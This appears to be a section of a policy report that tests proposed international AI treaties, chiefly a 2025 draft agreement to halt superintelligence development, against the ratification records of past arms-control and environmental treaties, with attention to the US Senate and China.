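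The Chinese military probably has the most direct stake in an agreement on weapons. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He favoured clear limits because commanders under pressure could otherwise come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If the army sees speed as a way to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, it has a reason to resist any rule that slows decisions, and the foreign ministry cannot overrule the army.

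Much less is publicly known about what Chinese AI companies, regulators and military officers would accept than about the views of American senators. The legislature's Standing Committee is very unlikely to refuse Xi, so the most useful evidence would be how the Chinese government defines an AI incident in writing, whether the armed forces join the dialogue, and which inspections Chinese negotiators will discuss.

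## Testing a draft AI treaty against the record

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI. It does not limit how powerful AI systems may become, and it has not entered into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. The European Union and 11 non-member states, including the United States, took part in the two years of talks. The negotiators left out most of what might have provoked opposition at home, but ratification has still been slow.

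### The Council of Europe's Framework Convention

Parties to the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, this includes keeping AI from undermining democratic institutions and telling users when content is AI-generated. The Greek news site Newsbeast adds that governments must match their measures to the severity and likelihood of the harm. European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* notes that a Conference of the Parties will follow up on how countries carry out the convention.

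The convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government must declare whether it will apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise with the United States and several allies, which had resisted binding rules for private companies. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The European Union declared that it would rely mainly on its existing AI Act. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use. The exemptions cover armed forces, laboratories and private industry, whose objections have done the most damage to other treaties.

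On October 23, 2026, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on May 15. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Union's ratification counts towards the five but not the three. None of its member countries has signed separately, so the other ratifications will have to come from signatories such as Britain, Norway and Ukraine. The United States signed on the first day, in September 2024, but has not ratified.

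Political opposition doesn't seem to explain the delay. The European Parliament backed the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, but the Union still took 20 months after signing to ratify it. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister praised the flexibility the convention leaves governments. The news site Meta.mk reported that a legal analysis and changes to national law would come before ratification. I suspect most signatories are in no hurry because the convention requires little of them and there is not much harm in waiting.

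Some reports of the convention's status are wrong. According to an August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force that November. The update listed Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but in the Dutch database Britain and Norway have only signed and France does not appear. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the official list.

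### Three proposals for stricter limits

Researchers have proposed much more demanding agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed one, a draft of fifteen articles that would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, whereas the American administration now uses the term for AI in general.

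*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Companies could train large models, but above a set amount of computation they would have to pass audits of the model, their security and their management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement that caps the computation used in training and recommends a five-year term. During the term, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

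None of these proposals has been negotiated, and Scher and colleagues present their numbers as guesses. They acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. Past treaties can still show which of the draft's clauses would run into trouble, although every comparison below extrapolates from weapons and environmental treaties to a technology that private companies develop.

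### Limits on training

The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. This would roll back current practice, since Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Companies could keep running their existing models, but a separate limit would prevent heavy retraining. AI developers, their investors and the companies building data centres for training would bear the cost.

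Scher and colleagues point out that governments have agreed before to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. But governments owned those ships and warheads, whereas a limit on AI training would take value from private companies. The Kyoto Protocol is a closer comparison because senators feared its cost.

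CFC makers expected regulation at home even without a treaty, but no federal law caps how much computation a company may use, so AI developers would be comparing the treaty with no limit at all. The draft might divide the industry, because it allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that its technical body considers safe. Companies that sell specialized AI could accept the treaty more easily than those trying to build the most capable general models.

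The conditional treaty would burden developers less, because they could continue after passing an audit, but it would raise a dispute over the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Some researchers they review want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, while others expect governments to have to show that a model is dangerous. A similar dispute in Congress has kept the United States out of the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals.

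Senators would also ask who could change the limits later. In the draft, the head of the technical body could tighten them immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an Executive Council made up initially of the United States and China. The American representative could veto any permanent change, a better safeguard than the Convention on Biological Diversity offered when senators objected to leaving questions to later conferences. But the president would control that veto, and the council could amend the main text of the agreement by consensus, so a president and China could rewrite it without another Senate vote. Senators would probably add a condition requiring their consent to amendments. Countries outside the council would have no vote on amendments, and their parliaments would probably object.

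### Inspecting private companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for letting international inspectors into private businesses. Senators attached conditions to it, and Congress also passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which sets out how inspectors may enter American sites and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

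The AI draft goes much further. It would require owners to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility with continuous monitoring. For medium-sized training runs, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to give written approval beforehand, and the company would have to show them all of its training code and data. Chemical inspectors only need to establish that a plant is not making weapons, whereas AI inspectors would read the company's most valuable secrets. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they would still know what they had read.

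Military and intelligence agencies would object too, because many of their computer clusters exceed the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites but admit that other countries might think this unfair. A national security exception like the one in the 1998 act would win votes in Washington, but China would surely want the same exception for its own facilities.

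The rules for inspecting suspicious sites are oddly weak by comparison. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one country demands goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Under the AI draft, the Executive Council must approve such an inspection by consensus, so if the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, China could veto the inspection. The consensus rule would reassure an American official worried about foreign inspectors, but it would give Senator Jim Banks, who doubts that anyone could monitor China's compliance, another reason to vote no. The draft would rely instead on continuous monitoring, whistleblowers and each country's intelligence agencies.

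A narrower first stage could answer some of these objections. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 100,000 chips to be easy to find from their size and power use, while clusters below 100 chips may be quite hard to find. They suggest governments could begin with the largest centres, citing as a precedent the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground explosions. Such an agreement might need fewer inspections and win more votes, though countries would have longer to hide smaller clusters.

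### Restrictions on research

The draft would restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. Each country would have to penalize violations, and American and Chinese officials could interview researchers. The burden would fall on AI companies, universities and chip makers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them might be feasible. But the wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the main AI conferences.

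They regret this part of their proposal but consider it necessary because the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of about three every year. To keep the same control over what people could build, governments would have to lower the monitoring threshold for chip clusters at the same rate. Starting from 16 chips, the threshold would fall below a single chip within three years, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers.

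The nuclear weapons laboratories are the closest comparison. Funding for safety research might do for AI researchers what Kennedy's promises did for the laboratories in 1963. Scher and colleagues mention a centre set up in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. But unlike weapons scientists, who already worked under government secrecy rules, AI researchers may expect to publish.

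American courts might also object. Since 1946 the United States has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have tested it. A treaty cannot override the Constitution, so a senator could reasonably doubt whether the United States could keep this promise.

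The research clause is probably the hardest to ratify, because no treaty in this report's record answered a similar objection. Kennedy got his treaty partly by dropping what was hardest to verify, but dropping the research clause would change what the AI agreement does. Finke accepts that a limit on computation alone will not stop AI from improving, and treats the limit as something to relax over time. That less ambitious goal would be easier to defend in the Senate.

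### Force and withdrawal

If a country appeared to be developing superintelligence, the draft would let other parties sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Parties would promise not to retaliate against an attack that was necessary and proportionate. These terms apply to attacks on members as well as non-members, so senators who approved the treaty would in effect be promising that the United States would not retaliate if China attacked an American data centre and met those conditions.

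In 1919, Senate opponents of the League of Nations similarly feared that the Treaty of Versailles would commit the country to war without Congress's approval. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 addressed this objection by letting each ally decide what action to take and by respecting its constitutional procedures. The Senate approved it 82 to 13. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the use of force unstated. Removing the clause would probably gain votes, but they fear it would weaken deterrence.

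The draft has no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Many arms treaties have a similar clause. But the country would first have to give up or disable all its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would also remain open to attack if it started work on superintelligence.

Supporters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty could answer complaints about its permanence by pointing to the right to withdraw, because the country would still have its weapons and laboratories. Under the AI draft, the United States would lose most of its AI industry if it left. Scher and colleagues designed it this way because a country could otherwise build up its chips as a member and then leave to race ahead. This safeguard makes other countries trust the treaty, but it is also the provision that would make a senator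 most reluctant to enter it.

Finke's version is closer to what Brent Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter suggested after the test ban's defeat. It would expire after five years unless the parties renewed it, and a country could leave with only four months' notice. He chose four months because that is how quickly a company has built a large data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started catching up. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as he assumes, a 12-month notice period would outlast that lead, and senators might worry that China would use the wait to catch up in secret.

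A short term also has drawbacks. Developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the five years preparing to expand as soon as it did. A president could probably agree to the two-year extension without another Senate vote, as Joe Biden did with New START, because the Senate would have approved the option as part of the treaty. New conditions for raising the cap might need another vote, depending on how the treaty described them.

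### Entry into force

None of the draft's fifteen articles deals with ratification or entry into force, although two of its deadlines run from the day it takes effect. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, every negotiating state would have to consent before the treaty took effect. If 30 countries negotiated it, any one of them could block it, as any of 44 states can block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

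A simpler rule would let the agreement take effect once the United States and China had both ratified it, since it would achieve little without either, and let other countries join later. The draft gives other countries a reason to join, because only members could own large groups of AI chips or buy them from other members. The Chemical Weapons Convention used trade restrictions in the same way, though on a much smaller scale. If the agreement instead required ratification by countries with, say, 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, a third country whose share became indispensable could demand concessions for ratifying, as Russia did over the Kyoto Protocol.

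### Binding the companies

The United States would need domestic law to make private developers comply, whichever legal form the president chose for the agreement. A political commitment between Trump and Xi could cover military AI or a channel for communicating about incidents, because presidents control the armed forces and diplomats. An executive agreement could use existing export laws to control chip sales abroad. But no current statute clearly lets a president cap the training of models inside the United States, make companies hand over their code to Chinese inspectors or punish researchers for publishing. The conditional treaty would also need a statute giving an American safety institute the power to pause a project.

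A treaty would therefore require the approval of two thirds of the Senate and then an ordinary law passed by both houses. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could constitutionally take private property if it paid the owners fairly, and the House would have to vote for those payments. If Congress approved the agreement by statute instead, the same law could contain the rules for companies, the penalties and the funding.

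With a treaty, a delay in passing the implementing law is a danger. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the implementing law, and inspectors did not visit American commercial plants until 2000. The AI draft gives countries 120 days from entry into force to locate their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. If the United States took as long as it did over chemical weapons, it would be in breach almost from the start. The Senate could avoid this by requiring the president to wait until the law had passed before depositing the instrument of ratification.

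### Ratification times and the pace of AI

A limit on computation loosens while governments wait to ratify it, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. The table applies the threefold yearly improvement cited by Scher and colleagues to the time that past treaties took.

| Treaty | From opening for signature to entry into force | Fall in the computation needed for the same ability over that time |
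|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 66 days | 1.2 times |
| Paris Agreement | 6 months | 1.8 times |
| New START | 10 months | 2.5 times |
| Montreal Protocol | 15 months | 4 times |
| Framework Convention on AI | Over 25 months, not yet in force | 10 times so far |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | 110 times |
| Kyoto Protocol | 6 years 11 months | 2,000 times |

The trend is a historical average and may not continue, so the longer estimates are very rough. They also leave out the years of negotiation before signing. But if an AI treaty took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention, a cap that was strict at signature could be nearly meaningless when it took effect. Negotiators could write in an automatic reduction or apply the limits provisionally until ratification. Either would require legislatures to accept commitments that they couldn't fully foresee or hadn't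 yet approved. Some of the researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review want to revise the threshold every year, and others as often as every couple of months, which is far faster than legislatures ratify treaties.

A crisis might speed up a treaty. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to agree a convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. But both agreements were modest. The 1963 treaty required no inspections, and the Chernobyl convention mainly required countries to tell one another about accidents. The convention also needed only three countries' consent to enter into force, and the United States did not ratify it until 1988.

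Other crises have delayed or ended ratification, as the invasion of Afghanistan did with SALT II and the bombing of Yugoslavia did with START II. Legislators became less willing to trust the other side, even though the danger of nuclear war remained. I expect an AI disaster would help a treaty if it looked like an accident that could have happened to anyone, and hurt it if it looked like a Chinese or American attack. Even after a disaster that helped, legislators would probably approve an incident-reporting agreement faster than a ban on research.

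### Is ratification the main obstacle?

Some people would argue that analysis should not start with ratification, because rivalry between the United States and China will stop an ambitious agreement long before any senator votes on it. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. This view describes the present situation well, since neither government has proposed a binding text.

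But verification and ratification are hard to separate. Senators who distrust China will want strong inspections, while companies and the armed forces will resist letting Chinese inspectors in. The Senate could reject a treaty over a verification system that satisfies both governments' experts. Chip technology might help by letting inspectors check how a chip is being used without seeing the code. Scher and colleagues think reliable versions would take two to five more years to develop.

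Others would prefer to avoid binding treaties. Companies could agree on common safety tests, and governments could make political commitments, within weeks. The Framework Convention partly supports this argument, because making it legally binding has taken more than two years even though it requires little. Voluntary promises are also easy to update as the technology changes. Finke encourages companies to turn their own conditions for releasing models into ones that an agreement could use, so company rules might make a treaty easier to reach.

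Competition weakens voluntary arrangements, because a company that slows down alone falls behind those that don't, and a promise that nobody can enforce gives it little protection. Scholefield and colleagues list many existing initiatives, from the OECD's principles to the AI safety summits, and report that many researchers find them insufficient because they depend on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Enforcement matters less for sharing information about incidents, where each side gains something even if the other is careless, than for a pause, which loses most of its value if one side cheats.

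A third view is that ratification should be difficult. The 2025 draft would let two governments amend the rules, restrict what scientists may study and approve indefinite surveillance of private computers. Its authors admit that someone could misuse these powers, but they think uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. It seems reasonable to require support from both parties for commitments of this size, and that support would also make the next president less likely to abandon them.

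The case for a high threshold is weaker when the agreement is narrow and easy to leave. It is also weaker if going without an agreement could do permanent damage, because a minority that blocks the treaty is then making an irreversible choice for everyone else. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify their agreement. A senator who put the chance far lower might see the same draft as a permanent loss of economic freedom in return for very little. Under the two-thirds rule, supporters have to persuade many senators who start out closer to that view.
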